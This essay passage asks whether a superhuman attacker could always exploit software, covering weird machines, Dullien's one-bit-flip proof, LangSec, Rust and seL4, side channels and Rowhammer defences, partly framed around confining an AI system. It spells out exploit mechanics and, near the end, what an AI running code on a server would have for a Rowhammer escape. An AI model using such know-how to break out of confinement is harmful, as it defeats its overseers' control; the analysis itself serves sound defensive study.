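Everyone in the record of attack classes so far was human, with a human memory and a working life of a few decades. Two board games show how little we can learn from such a record about a searcher without those limits. Go professionals had studied their game for centuries and mostly agreed that invading a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game was bad play. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo began doing it and winning, and professionals soon copied the move. In checkers, the best human players believed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and in 2007 a computer search proved them right. Strong players of each game had broadly agreed before the computers arrived, but their agreement did not show which game still had good moves that everybody had missed.

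Attack classes could resemble either game. Perhaps people have found most of the important ones, and a superhuman searcher would add a few and then run out. Or perhaps human researchers share blind spots that another kind of searcher would not have. A dozen discoveries over half a century fit both possibilities. We also can't estimate a machine's rate of discovery by multiplying the human rate by the machine's speed, because more research effort has not visibly raised the human rate so far.

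The closest thing to a smarter attacker in the historical record is a later one. A security researcher from 2018 would have a large advantage over careful engineers who set up a computer in 1995 with every precaution known at the time. The researcher would know about timing attacks, fault attacks and return-oriented programming. If the computer had one of Intel's then-new processors and let the researcher run a program on it, an attack on speculative execution might work too.

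Much of the 2018 researcher's advantage came from 23 years of other people's experiments rather than from greater intelligence. The advantage would also vary greatly between machines. Rowhammer would probably fail on the less densely packed memory chips of 1995. A machine that held no secret keys, ran nobody else's programs and accepted only short messages in a fixed format would have offered few openings for any of these attacks. Researchers have seldom attacked such machines with later knowledge and published the results, so we can't learn from the historical record how often the machines would withstand attack.

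## Does theory say that complex software will always be exploitable?

Some computer scientists have defined exactly what an exploit is and asked which programs can have one. Their results suggest that exploitable programs are common and that it is hard to prove a particular program safe, but they don't show that every program is exploitable. One researcher, for example, proved that a small server resists an attacker who can corrupt its memory.

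### Programming a machine nobody designed

The term *weird machine* comes from a 2009 talk, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*. The computer scientist Sergey Bratus used it to mean the unintended computer that an attacker finds inside a program and controls through chosen inputs. In return-oriented programming, for example, this computer's instructions are fragments of the victim's code, and its program is the attacker's list of their addresses.

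Dullien gave the idea a precise definition in 2017. He starts from the machine the programmer wants, which he calls the *intended finite-state machine*. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states, and each input moves it from one state to another. For example, a ticket barrier has two states, locked and unlocked. A valid ticket unlocks it, and a person walking through locks it again. In principle, every real program is a finite-state machine because every computer has limited memory, though the number of states may be enormous.

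The programmer has only a general-purpose computer, so they write a program that makes it imitate the intended machine. The computer's memory can take on far more configurations than the intended machine has states, and Dullien sorts these configurations into three kinds:

- A *sane* state represents a state of the intended machine.
- A *transitory* state occurs on the way from one sane state to the next, and leads there whatever the attacker does.
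- A *weird* state is any other configuration.

Suppose the barrier's software stores 0 for locked and 1 for unlocked. If a fault puts a 7 there, the software is in a weird state, but it cannot detect this and keeps running its normal instructions. If the motor locks the gate only when the number is 0, and the counter counts people only when it is 1, passengers can walk through uncounted.

Programs enter weird states through programming mistakes, hardware faults such as Rowhammer, or damaged data on a disk. Each further input usually moves the program to another weird state, so the inputs act as instructions. Under Dullien's definition, exploitation means bringing the program to a suitable sane state, pushing it into a weird one, and then sending inputs that break a security property. Dullien (2016), in *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, adds that people who attack the same product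 repeatedly build libraries for its weird machine, much as ordinary programmers do. A defence that blocks one trick may therefore delay such an attacker only once.

### One flipped bit against a linked list

Dullien's main example is a server that keeps secrets. A user sends a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers, and the server stores them as a pair. If anyone later sends the same password with any nonzero second number, the server prints the secret and deletes the pair. The server holds at most 5,000 pairs.

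An attacker who doesn't know a password should do no better than guessing. There are 2^32 possible passwords, about 4.3 billion, so an attacker who sends *n* messages should have at most an *n*/2^32 chance of getting the secret. Dullien makes this precise as a game in which the attacker sends some messages, the defender stores a random password and a random secret, and the attacker sends more messages. The attacker can also pause the program once, at any moment, and flip any single bit of memory outside the first seven cells, which act as the processor's registers.

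The first version of the server keeps each pair in a record of three neighbouring cells, which hold the password, the secret and a *pointer*, the address of the next record. The records form a *linked list*, and the server looks up a password by following the pointers from one record to the next. A second linked list connects the empty records.

The attack takes six steps:

1. The attacker stores three pairs. The defender's pair goes into the next free record, in cells 9 to 11.
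2. The attacker withdraws two of his pairs and stores two new ones in the space they leave. One of these now occupies cells 6 to 8, just before the defender's record, and the pointer in the other leads to cell 6.
3. He flips one bit of that pointer, which changes the 6 to a 7.
4. The server now reads cells 7 to 9 as a record, as the table below shows.
5. The attacker sends his own secret as if it were a password. The server finds a match, prints cell 8, and adds the supposed record to the list of empty ones. To do so it overwrites the record's pointer, cell 9, with the address of the next empty record, which is 12.
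6. The defender's password is now 12. The attacker sends 12, and the server prints the defender's secret.

| Cell | Real contents | What the server takes it for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The attacker's secret | A password |
| 8 | The attacker's pointer | A secret |
| 9 | The defender's password | A pointer |

The attacker never makes the server run an instruction out of order. Dullien points this out because many defences check only that a program jumps to permitted places, and such a defence would not have detected this attack.

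### The same server without pointers

The second version keeps its pairs in one row and searches from the beginning each time. It is slower, but its memory contains no pointers for the attacker to corrupt. Flipping a single bit can change a stored password or secret, which may make two passwords equal, or it can make a full slot look empty or an empty one look full.

Dullien proves this version safe by showing that an attacker without the flip can imitate one who has it. If the attacker flips a bit in a password he knows, the imitator can withdraw the secret stored under that password and store it again under the altered one. Because the server always fills the first empty slot, the imitator may first have to fill up to 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and withdraw them afterwards. That takes up to 9,998 extra messages, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000. If the attacker doesn't know the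 password, flipping a bit only turns one unknown random number into another. When a flip makes two passwords equal, the imitator gets the same output by using a spare password that nobody else sends.

The imitator has no special power, so the ordinary limit applies to him. He sends at most *n* + 10,000 messages, and his chance of success is at most (*n* + 10,000)/2^32. The attacker with the flip can do no better, so the flip adds at most 10,000/2^32, or about 2.3 in a million.

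Dullien states a stronger result, that the flip doesn't give the attacker even one bit of advantage. In his notation, this means the chance of success is at most *n*/2^31, twice the chance from guessing. The imitation argument proves this only when *n* is at least 10,000, because the limit it gives is (*n* + 10,000)/2^32. For an attacker who sends 100 messages, the argument limits the chance to about 1 in 425,000, while the stated result would limit it to about 1 in 21 million. Both chances are tiny, and the difference probably comes from the argument being loose rather than from a real attack.

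The proof is incomplete in two other ways. It relies on two lemmas, one about the program's transitory states and one about the possible effects of a flip. Dullien states both without proof, saying that readers can easily check them against the code. The second lemma also seems to omit flips in empty slots, which Dullien had covered in his 2016 slides. After such a flip, the server either still treats the slot as empty or prints a zero when someone guesses the slot's new password, and then carries on normally.

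### How much the proof covers

Dullien's result applies to every strategy the attacker could use, so a superhuman attacker with one flip and *n* messages faces the same limit as a foolish one. Within the game, the server is not a rich domain in Yudkowsky's sense, because Dullien found an absolute limit without having to list the attacker's strategies.

However, small changes to the rules of the game break this limit. Just before the server prints a secret, a register holds that secret's address. If the attacker could also flip bits in registers, he could send his own password, then flip one bit of the address so that the server prints the defender's secret from the next slot instead of his own.

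A second gap appears in ordinary use, because the program in the paper's appendix clears the password but leaves the secret in memory when it hands the secret over. This does no harm in Dullien's game, where the defender never withdraws anything. If a real user withdrew a secret, the attacker could flip one bit of the cleared password cell, so that it held a power of two he knows, and then send that number to receive the old secret. Clearing both cells would prevent this, and the 2016 slides do describe an empty slot as two zeros.

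Either gap is easy to close in a 45-line program, but in a large one, someone would first have to notice that the guarantee depended on users never withdrawing anything.

Dullien also distinguishes proofs of *correctness* from proofs of *unexploitability*. A proof of correctness shows that no input can push a program into a weird state as long as the hardware works. A proof of unexploitability shows that the weird states a given attacker can reach are all harmless. A linked-list server could be proven correct and still leak its secrets in a Rowhammer attack.

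### Input as a language

Dullien's attacker already has a way to put the program into a weird state. *Language-theoretic security*, or LangSec, studies how inputs push programs into such states. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2011) argue in *The Science of Insecurity* that a huge share of insecurity comes from message formats that nobody can process securely without solving a provably unsolvable problem.

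In the theory of formal languages, a *language* is a set of strings of characters, and a *recogniser* is a program that decides whether a string belongs to it. For a form that asks for a date as eight digits, the language is the set of eight-digit strings that are real dates. In LangSec, a program's valid inputs are treated as a language, and a recogniser should check each whole input before any other code acts on it.

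Many programs scatter their input checks through the code that acts on the input, as Bratus and Patterson (2012) describe in *Shotgun parsers in the cross-hairs*. Such a program may act on the first half of a message before it detects that the second half is malformed. A keynote at Troopers (2015), a security conference, recommended that programs check all the syntax before acting on a message, even if they have to read to the end of it.

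A recogniser can prevent flaws like Heartbleed, which was found in the OpenSSL encryption library in 2014. A computer could send a server some data with a number giving its length, and the server would send the data back. The server didn't check the number, so if it was too large, the reply also contained whatever came next in memory, which could include passwords and keys. A recogniser would have rejected any message whose stated length didn't match its contents.

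Some formats are much harder to check than others:

| Kind of format | Example | Can a recogniser always decide? | Can we always check that two recognisers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns (*regular*) | A date | Yes | Yes |
| Nesting readable in one pass (*deterministic context-free*) | Matched brackets | Yes | Yes |
| Any nested grammar (*context-free*) | Grammars that allow several readings | Yes | No |
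| Formats that contain programs | A document valid only if its script finishes | No | No |

The last row follows from a theorem Alan Turing published in 1936. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will eventually stop. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the checker's answer, and the checker would be wrong. So no checker can answer correctly for every program, and no recogniser can accept exactly those documents whose scripts finish.

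The last column matters when two programs handle the same message, as in request smuggling. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) generalizes these attacks into the *parse tree differential attack*, which looks for messages that two programs interpret differently. If the format is too powerful, no general procedure can establish that two programs interpret every message the same way.

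Postel's principle is an old rule of Internet engineering that programs should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) blame misreadings of this rule for much of the Internet's insecurity. Two programs that accept the same malformed message may well interpret it differently.

LangSec's advice is therefore to choose the simplest input format that does the job and reject any input that doesn't fit it. LangSec's *The Tower of Babel* describes the aim as separating the protocols that programmers can implement securely from those they cannot. The advice covers only how programs read their input. For example, a bank's recogniser would accept a correctly formed request to move money out of a stranger's account, so other code has to refuse it.

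Turing's theorem does not imply that all software is exploitable. It rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as Dullien did. The theorem also strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory. On a real computer, one could in principle check every state, but even Dullien's toy machine, with 65,536 cells of 32 bits, has 2^2,097,152 states, too many to check in practice.

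Undecidability limits a superhuman attacker too, because intelligence can't produce a procedure that Turing proved impossible. But the attacker needs only one working exploit and can confirm it by running it, while the defender needs a proof that no exploit exists.

### Two applications from 2026

*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It argues that any TLS library that can store sessions, do arithmetic, branch on a condition and repeat a step can carry out any computation, so weird machines in TLS are unavoidable.

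As a demonstration, they wrote a server that should release a secret only over a strongly encrypted connection. It checks the encryption strength once, at the start. The client then renegotiates a weaker connection, which TLS 1.2 allows, and the server still releases the secret. The attack exploits the assumption that what a system has checked won't change before the system uses it, as attackers were already doing in the 1970s. The team also wrote a program that rechecks the connection before every read, and it detected the change.

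By the paper's own argument, the flawed server and the careful program are both Turing-complete, so Turing-completeness can't be what makes the server insecure. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether a program is correct. Dullien had already called it the wrong measure in 2016, since it is easy to design a machine that can compute anything and breaks no security property. Collins and colleagues say they give only proof sketches for their two theorems. The second theorem uses a small, fixed-size record as memory, whereas a Turing machine needs unlimited memory. They tested only a version of OpenSSL that no longer receives security updates, and based their comparison with BoringSSL, Google's alternative library, on its documentation. The paper shows that correct library functions can combine into an insecure program, but not that every TLS program is insecure.

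Cohen and Fogel (2026) give stronger practical evidence in *Weird Machine Compositors*. They work for a security company and studied platforms that link AI models to a firm's other services. For example, a workflow might read a customer's form, ask a model for a reply and email it. On one such platform, n8n, users write small JavaScript expressions in their workflows. n8n tried to make these safe by rewriting any names that could reach the underlying system. The rewriting code handled 25 of the 72 kinds of syntax element in the JavaScript specification that Cohen and Fogel used.

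Cohen and Fogel escaped from this protection three times between December 2025 and February 2026. n8n fixed the first escape within 48 hours and released nine more security fixes in January. In February a single expression got past all nine because it escaped at an earlier stage of processing than they covered. Cohen and Fogel also found a form that evaluated its contents twice, treating a visitor's text as data on the first pass and running it as code on the second. n8n removed the second pass, which the form didn't need.

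Cohen and Fogel conclude that no one can fix protections that list what is dangerous in a whole programming language, partly because each new version of the language adds syntax that the list doesn't cover. Two older protections, Java's SecurityManager and the JavaScript sandbox vm2, failed in much the same way. The pattern is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that such protections can't be fixed. Cohen and Fogel confirmed an escape through only one of the 47 unhandled elements, and their paper contradicts itself about whether they tested the rest.

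Their remedy is close to LangSec's. They would accept only the elements that workflows need, and run the expressions in a separate process with no access to stored passwords. Restricting the elements is not enough by itself. Their own table of failures includes expr-eval, a small evaluator built on a list of permitted operations, which had a serious vulnerability in 2025.

### Common, but not universal

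*How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, makes the boldest general claim, describing exploitability as "a deep computational property of the underlying system". The essay introduces work by Thomas Benjamin and colleagues, who showed that attackers can use hidden timing effects inside a processor as a general-purpose computer. It also cites more than 50 families of unintended behaviour that researchers have found in modern processors since Spectre and Meltdown. It argues that a programmer's mistake is only one of many ways to reach a weird machine, and that attackers will find others if someone fixes it.

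This is a generalisation from cases, and the essay introduces it with the word "empirically". It has the same problem as the historical record, in which systems that resisted attack leave little trace. Unintended computation is also not always a security failure. An attacker who can add numbers in a processor's cache gains nothing unless the result gives him something he wasn't allowed to have.

Dullien claims more cautiously, from long practice, that unexploitable programs are the exception given enough time to prepare an exploit, and that a program can become exploitable at a much lower level of complexity than people think. He attributes this intuition to practitioners in general. The linked-list server supports it, since one ordinary data structure and one flipped bit were enough to make it exploitable. He also lists flaws that much of the field was confident nobody could exploit, until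 it was proved wrong. These include one in the Apache web server and the random bit flips of Rowhammer.

The flat-array server disproves the universal claim. Theory doesn't yet provide a measure of how the difficulty of such proofs grows with program size. Engineers have proved much larger programs correct, but under Dullien's definitions that doesn't make them unexploitable when the hardware fails. For a browser or an operating system, with millions of lines and pointers nearly everywhere, it seems reasonable to assume that a capable attacker who can corrupt memory will usually find a way to exploit the corruption. That assumption is unjustified for a program of a few dozen lines with a simple input format.

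### Side channels and the limits of the model

Dullien's intended machine communicates only through the values it prints, so a program can leak a secret through its running time without leaving its sane states. Even the flat-array server leaks a little this way. When it stores a pair, it searches from the beginning for an empty slot, so a user can estimate from the delay how many slots are already full. That number isn't a stored secret, and the security property doesn't protect it. Spectre is more serious because it leaks secrets through the processor's cache, which is not part of Dullien's model.

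*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) defines exploits in a way that can include such leaks. It compares the language a programmer writes in with the lower-level language the program runs in. An exploit is an interaction with the running program that produces behaviour no interaction at the programmer's level could produce. In SQL injection, for example, the programmer means to look up one user by number, but the running program builds its query as text, so a visitor who types more than a number may receive the whole table.

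Their definition doesn't count a weird state that has no unusual effect. It does count a jump between two sane states that the intended machine doesn't connect, which they say Dullien's definition leaves out. One odd result is that a program that stores everyone's passwords unprotected counts as unexploitable, because it does that at the programmer's level too.

Paykin and colleagues also give an example in which a fix removes every exploit. They translate a small language without negative numbers into one that has them, which lets an attacker make a program print −1. If the programmer adds a check that prints nothing when the number is negative, an exploit remains, because the original program always prints something. If the check prints 0 instead, no exploits remain. More generally, they show that a translation has no exploits if it preserves every security property of every program against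 every attacker in the model.

Their timing example is a password check that compares a guess letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. At the programmer's level, an attacker learns only whether the whole guess was right, so he may need about 209 billion guesses to find a password of eight lowercase letters. If he can also measure how long each check takes, he can find the letters one at a time, with at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses once he knows the length.

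This counts as an exploit because Paykin and colleagues included running time in the lower-level language. If they had left it out, the password check would count as safe under the same definition. Their method can show that a modelled effect gives an attacker something new, but people still have to choose which effects to model.

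## Have any attack classes been eliminated?

Dullien's flat-array server survives a flipped bit because its memory contains no pointers to corrupt. Engineers have tried the same approach on whole classes of attack. In *elimination by construction*, they change the tools so that nobody can make the mistake, rather than finding and fixing each flaw. Similarly, many diesel nozzles are too wide for a petrol car's tank, so drivers can't fill a petrol car with diesel. The petrol nozzle still fits a diesel car, though, and drivers make that mistake regularly.

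Eliminating an attack class requires a fix that works and reaches every system still in use. Engineers can close the class in new code while older code stays vulnerable. They can also close it in one layer of a system, such as the programming language, and leave it open in the processor underneath.

### Memory errors

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for some data, or keeps using space it has already given up. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) traces these errors to operations that are safe only under a condition the programmer has to guarantee. In the language C, for example, reading the tenth item of a list is safe only if the list has at least ten items. A C list doesn't record its own length, so the running program can't check this automatically.

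Checks that programmers write themselves can still fail. Kern, a security engineer at Google, gives the example of a C function that adds two numbers to get a position in a list of 42 items. It checks that neither number is negative, that their sum isn't negative, and that the sum is below 42. If the first number is the largest that fits in its format, adding 2 makes the sum wrap round to a large negative number, which the check for a negative sum should catch. But the C standard lets a compiler assume that such a wrap never happens, so gcc, a widely used compiler, deleted that check as unnecessary. The finished program read memory more than eight billion bytes before the start of the list.

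In the programming language Rust, a list stores its length, and the program checks every requested position against it. If the position is too high, the program stops or reports an error. The Rust compiler also works out how long each reference can stay in use, and rejects any program where a reference could outlast the data it refers to. Java and Go give similar protection while the program runs, by freeing memory only when nothing refers to it.

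Some code, such as code that controls hardware, needs operations that the compiler can't check. Rust programmers have to put these operations in blocks marked "unsafe", so experts have much less code to review by hand. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in these blocks.

Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019 and left most of the old C and C++ in place. The figures below come from Google (2022), Google (2024) and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

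| Year | Memory errors reported in Android | Share of all reported vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2023 | Slightly more than in 2022 | Lower than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | No count given | Below 20% |

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. In roughly five million lines of Rust, his team had found one, or 0.2 per million lines. It was a buffer overflow in an image-decoding library, and they fixed it before release. One flaw is too few for a precise rate, but the usual 95% range for a count of one goes up to about 5.6. Even that many flaws would be 1.1 per million lines, some 900 times fewer than in C and C++. The comparison probably makes Rust look a little safer than it is, because researchers have had many more years to search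 the older code.

The old code became safer too, because people kept finding and fixing its flaws. Google models this as exponential decay. If a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average, about 14% of flaws (e^(−5/2.5)) remain after five years, so new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A larger study of open-source software implies a factor of 3.4.

This decay is weaker evidence than the Rust figures against the argument about smarter attackers. It measures how quickly human researchers and their tools have found flaws, and the flaws that remain are the ones they missed. A better searcher could find more of them, but the checked parts of Rust should have almost none to find.

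Old code can still contain buffer overflows. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), Android's November 2026 update fixed a critical one in C++ code that makes preview images, in a file that dates from 2017. An attacker could exploit the flaw without the user touching anything, though nobody had reported an attack. About 43.6% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive any fix.

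### Whether attackers moved elsewhere

Closing a class may achieve little if attackers switch to other flaws. Google reported in 2022 that Android's security bulletins had listed around 20 vulnerabilities a month for four years, even as memory errors became much rarer. Dividing each year's count of memory errors by their share of all vulnerabilities gives rough totals of 293 in 2019, 236 in 2022 and 150 in 2024. The number of other vulnerabilities found rose from about 70 to 151, then fell to 114. The total still fell by about half between 2019 and 2024.

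The vulnerabilities that remained were also less serious on average. In 2022, memory errors made up 36% of Android's reported vulnerabilities, but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of those that an attacker could exploit remotely. An attacker who corrupts a program's memory can often take over everything the program has access to, while a mistake in a permission check usually exposes only what that check protects.

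So harm probably decreased on Android, at least on phones that still receive updates. The evidence is less clear for computing as a whole. Google's yearly count of exploited zero-days was around 100 in 2021, a little over 60 in 2022 and 90 in 2025, with no clear trend.

### Injection

The standard defence against SQL injection is the *parameterised query*. The programmer writes the database command with a placeholder, as in "find the user whose number is ?", and sends the visitor's text separately. The database has already fixed the meaning of the command, so it can only treat the text as a value, however cleverly the visitor writes it.

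Programmers can still forget to use the placeholder, so Google changed the function that sends commands to the database so that it accepts only a special type of text called TrustedSqlString. Programs can build this type only from fixed text in their own source code. If a programmer joins a visitor's input to a command, the program won't compile. Google deals with cross-site scripting similarly, with page templates that automatically neutralise any code in a visitor's text.

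Kern reports that hundreds of Google applications have used the safe database functions for more than a decade with no reported SQL injections. Hundreds of complex web applications built on the safe templates have together averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. These are Google's figures about its own products, and they count only reported flaws. But Google pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, so many people have had a reason to look for them.

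The protection assumes that programmers mean well. Kern says a determined programmer could convert a visitor's text into a TrustedSqlString one character at a time by looking up each character in a table of fixed letters. He says that honest programmers hardly ever do this, and that the protection isn't meant for code whose author may be hostile. The protection would therefore be a poor safeguard against an AI system that writes the code itself.

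Outside Google, SQL injection still ranks high on lists of the most dangerous weaknesses, although parameterised queries have been available for decades. Most organisations let each programmer choose whether to use them, whereas Google rejects any code that breaks its rule and has a small team of experts review every exception.

### Hardware that checks memory

People will run C and C++ programs for many years, so some chipmakers try to catch memory errors as they happen. With *memory tagging*, the processor labels each 16-byte piece of memory with one of 16 tags, and each pointer carries the tag of the memory it may use. If the tags don't match when the program uses a pointer, the processor stops the program. An overflow usually runs into memory with a different tag, so this check catches it.

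An attacker who knows the tags can get past this check. In 2024 researchers from Seoul National University, Samsung and Georgia Tech published TikTag, an attack that uses speculative execution to learn the tags. On a Google Pixel 8 it found the right tag more than 95% of the time.

Apple introduced *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, its own version of memory tagging, in September 2025. It adds allocators that place data more safely in memory and rules that keep the tags confidential. MacRumors' *iPhone 17 Introduces 'Groundbreaking' New Memory Security Feature* (2025) quotes Apple's claim that attacks will become "significantly more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain", which falls short of claiming to eliminate them.

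In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced the first public exploit that corrupts kernel memory on Apple's M5 chip with this protection switched on. According to *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026), it starts from an ordinary user account on a Mac and ends with full control of the machine. It uses two vulnerabilities and, much like Dullien's attack on the linked-list server, changes only data and never redirects the program to different code. Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped Calif find the vulnerabilities and develop the exploit.

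The attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine, which is much easier than breaking in from outside. Privacy Guides' *First Public Kernel Memory Exploit of on Apple's M5 Chip Found* (2026) reports that Calif was withholding the full details until Apple had a fix, so outsiders could not yet judge whether the weakness was in the tagging itself or in something it doesn't cover. Either way, memory corruption was still possible on the best-protected Macs. Older Macs don't have this protection, which requires an A19 or M5 processor or later.

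CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, comes closer to eliminating the class. It replaces each pointer with a *capability*, which includes the limits of the memory it may access and a hidden bit that marks it as genuine. If a program alters a capability in a way the rules don't allow, the processor clears the bit and the capability stops working, so an attacker has no secret tag to guess.

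CHERI has gaps too. It can miss an overflow from one field of a record into the next, because the overflow can stay within the capability's limits. Stopping a program from using memory it has freed takes extra software that cancels old capabilities. Arm released a prototype board with CHERI in 2022, but almost no computer in ordinary use has it.

### Software with a proof

A proof can rule out many classes of attack at once. seL4 is a *microkernel*, a small operating system core that controls what every other program can access. Its designers proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of C do exactly what the specification requires, which rules out buffer overflows and many other errors. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the proof is about 480,000 lines long and took 11 person-years, compared with two to design and write the kernel. If the effort grew only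 in proportion to the code, a million lines would take about 1,100 person-years.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such software against professional attackers in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The attackers, known as the "Red Team", first had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They took over a quadcopter in flight by making it ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer.

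Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, writing about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines with methods that support proofs. The Red Team had another six weeks and could not break in. The quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for critical functions and one for Linux and a camera program. In the next phase, the Red Team started with full control of the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera program but could not leave that partition or disturb the flight.

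DARPA (2025) describes a final test in which the Red Team failed again, on a Boeing helicopter flying with two test pilots on board. DARPA also took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, and Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 team, reported that the hackers there also failed.

The Red Team had broken into the original quadcopter in the same six weeks, so the comparison is fair evidence that the new software made a large difference. However, DARPA and the seL4 team both had an interest in a good result, and a few weeks is a short time to look for an attack, as Fogh's failed attempt at Meltdown shows. The proof is stronger evidence for the attacks it covers, because it doesn't depend on the attackers' skill.

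| Proven system | What its designers proved | What they assumed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The code matches its specification and can keep partitions separate | The hardware works correctly, and timing is not covered |
| HACMS quadcopter | It has no memory errors, drops unauthenticated or malformed messages, and acts on every valid message it receives | Attackers have no physical access, the hardware works correctly, and jamming can still block messages |
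| CompCert, a C compiler | The compiled program behaves as the C source requires | The model of the processor is accurate, and (at first) an unproven part that reads the source is correct |

The assumptions about CompCert failed. In 2011 John Regehr's team reported finding 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. A few were in CompCert, all in the part that reads the source or in the processor model. The team used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no errors in the part with a proof, although every other compiler they tested had errors in the corresponding part.

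### Closed classes that reopened from below

Spectre gets past correct bounds checks in a Rust program by exploiting what the processor reads before a check finishes. Rust's guarantee covers the program's results, not the traces these reads leave in the cache. Rust can therefore prevent memory errors while the secrets those errors used to expose still leak through the processor.

After Kocher's 1996 paper on timing attacks, cryptographers developed *constant-time* code, in which a secret never determines which instruction runs next or which memory address the program reads, and is never an input to an instruction whose duration varies. In Kocher's example, the computer multiplied only when a bit of the key was 1. A constant-time version performs the same steps for every key. It always multiplies, then selects the correct result by computing *b* × (result with multiplication) + (1 − *b*) ×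 (result without), where *b* is the bit.

In 2022 Yingchen Wang, Riccardo Paccagnella and colleagues published Hertzbleed, an attack that recovers keys from constant-time code. Modern processors change their clock speed to stay within power and heat limits, and the power they use depends slightly on the data they process. The same instructions can therefore take different amounts of time for different keys. Power analysis had normally required measurements at the machine, but Hertzbleed needs only timings, which an attacker can take over a network. The researchers extracted full keys from two constant-time implementations of the encryption method SIKE, in 36 and 89 hours.

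GoFetch, published in 2024, exploits a feature of Apple's M-series chips that tries to load data before a program needs it. The chip examines values in memory, and if one looks like an address, it fetches whatever is stored there. Constant-time code never uses a secret as an address, but the chip may do so anyway. The attacker, who needs a program running on the same machine, chooses inputs so that a value inside the calculation looks like an address only if a guess about the key is right. The state of the cache then shows whether the guess was correct. The attack recovered keys from four cryptographic implementations, two of them designed to resist quantum computers.

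In both cases, programmers had relied on processor behaviour that the manufacturers had never promised. Arm and Intel now document modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever the data. These modes can't stop Hertzbleed, because the length of a clock cycle changes even though the instructions still take the same number of cycles.

Spectre, Hertzbleed and GoFetch let an attacker read secrets but not change anything. Rowhammer is worse because it lets an attacker flip bits in memory. A flipped bit in seL4's memory could break the isolation its designers proved, because the proof assumes that memory keeps what the kernel writes there.

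### How much is still open

By the mid-2020s, engineers had nearly eliminated memory errors from new Rust code, and Google had nearly eliminated two kinds of injection from its own applications. Most existing software is neither new Rust code nor a Google application. C, C++ and assembly make up over 70% of Android's platform code, according to undated documentation from the Android Open Source Project. A 2024 report by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cited by Cybersecurity Dive, found that more than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages.

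Telephone companies eliminated one old attack almost everywhere. Callers could control the companies' equipment with a 2,600-hertz tone until the companies moved the control signals to a separate network. The last line in the continental United States that responded to the tone, in Wawina, Minnesota, went out of service in 2006, decades after callers discovered the attack. But the new network's security relied on only telephone companies having access, and in 2014 researchers showed how an outsider who got access could track phones and intercept calls.

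The telephone companies could eliminate an attack class because they owned the equipment, whereas nobody owns all the world's C code. Someone who builds a single computer to confine an AI system has a similar advantage with its software, since they can choose every program on it and keep the number small. But they would probably still buy the processor and memory from manufacturers whose chips behave in undocumented ways.

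## Do physical limits bound what an attacker can reach?

An undocumented weakness in a chip helps an attacker only if the attacker can reach it and get something useful back. However clever the attacker is, they can send out only as much information as the available channels carry. Supporters of the physical rejoinder to Yudkowsky therefore deny that narrow systems are rich domains, because every strategy, including those nobody can list, has to pass through a few openings whose capacity engineers can measure.

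### What Rowhammer needs

Rowhammer is a good test of the rejoinder because people who expect a superhuman attacker to win often cite it. In 2022 an engineer with a career in combined hardware and software systems argued in an online discussion that published Rowhammer attacks work only when the target more or less cooperates. The middle column below lists the engineer's conditions for a successful attack and ways to deny them. The last column covers an AI system whose developers let it run code on an ordinary server.

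| The attacker needs | How a defender can deny it | An AI running code on a server |
|---|---|---|
| The exact hardware and operating system | Use unusual, purpose-built parts | Can often find out by running tests |
| A part of memory worth changing | Keep no page tables or access settings there | Has many targets |
| A program of its own on the machine | Run code only from read-only memory | Has this by design |
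| Minutes to days without interruption | Give outside code no long runs | Often has this |
| No fast memory scrubbing | Repair errors continually | Depends on the server |
| No replicas that vote | Use three computers and follow the majority | Rarely faces any |
| A system that survives stray flips | Shut down after a crash and investigate | Depends on the operators |

*Scrubbing* means the hardware regularly reads through the memory and corrects errors. Common schemes can repair one flipped bit in each 64-bit word, so an attacker has to flip several bits of the same word between two passes. The time between passes grows with the size of the memory. At 100 megabytes a second, scrubbing one megabyte takes 10 milliseconds, which is shorter than the 64 milliseconds between recharges. Scrubbing a terabyte at that speed takes nearly three hours.

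Voting helps because the attacker has to cause the same error in two of three computers at once. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping the right bit in any one computer, independently of the others. The chance of flipping it in at least two is about 3 in a million. An attacker who tried once a minute would need about eight months on average. By then the computers would have disagreed about 1,000 times, giving the operators plenty of warning.

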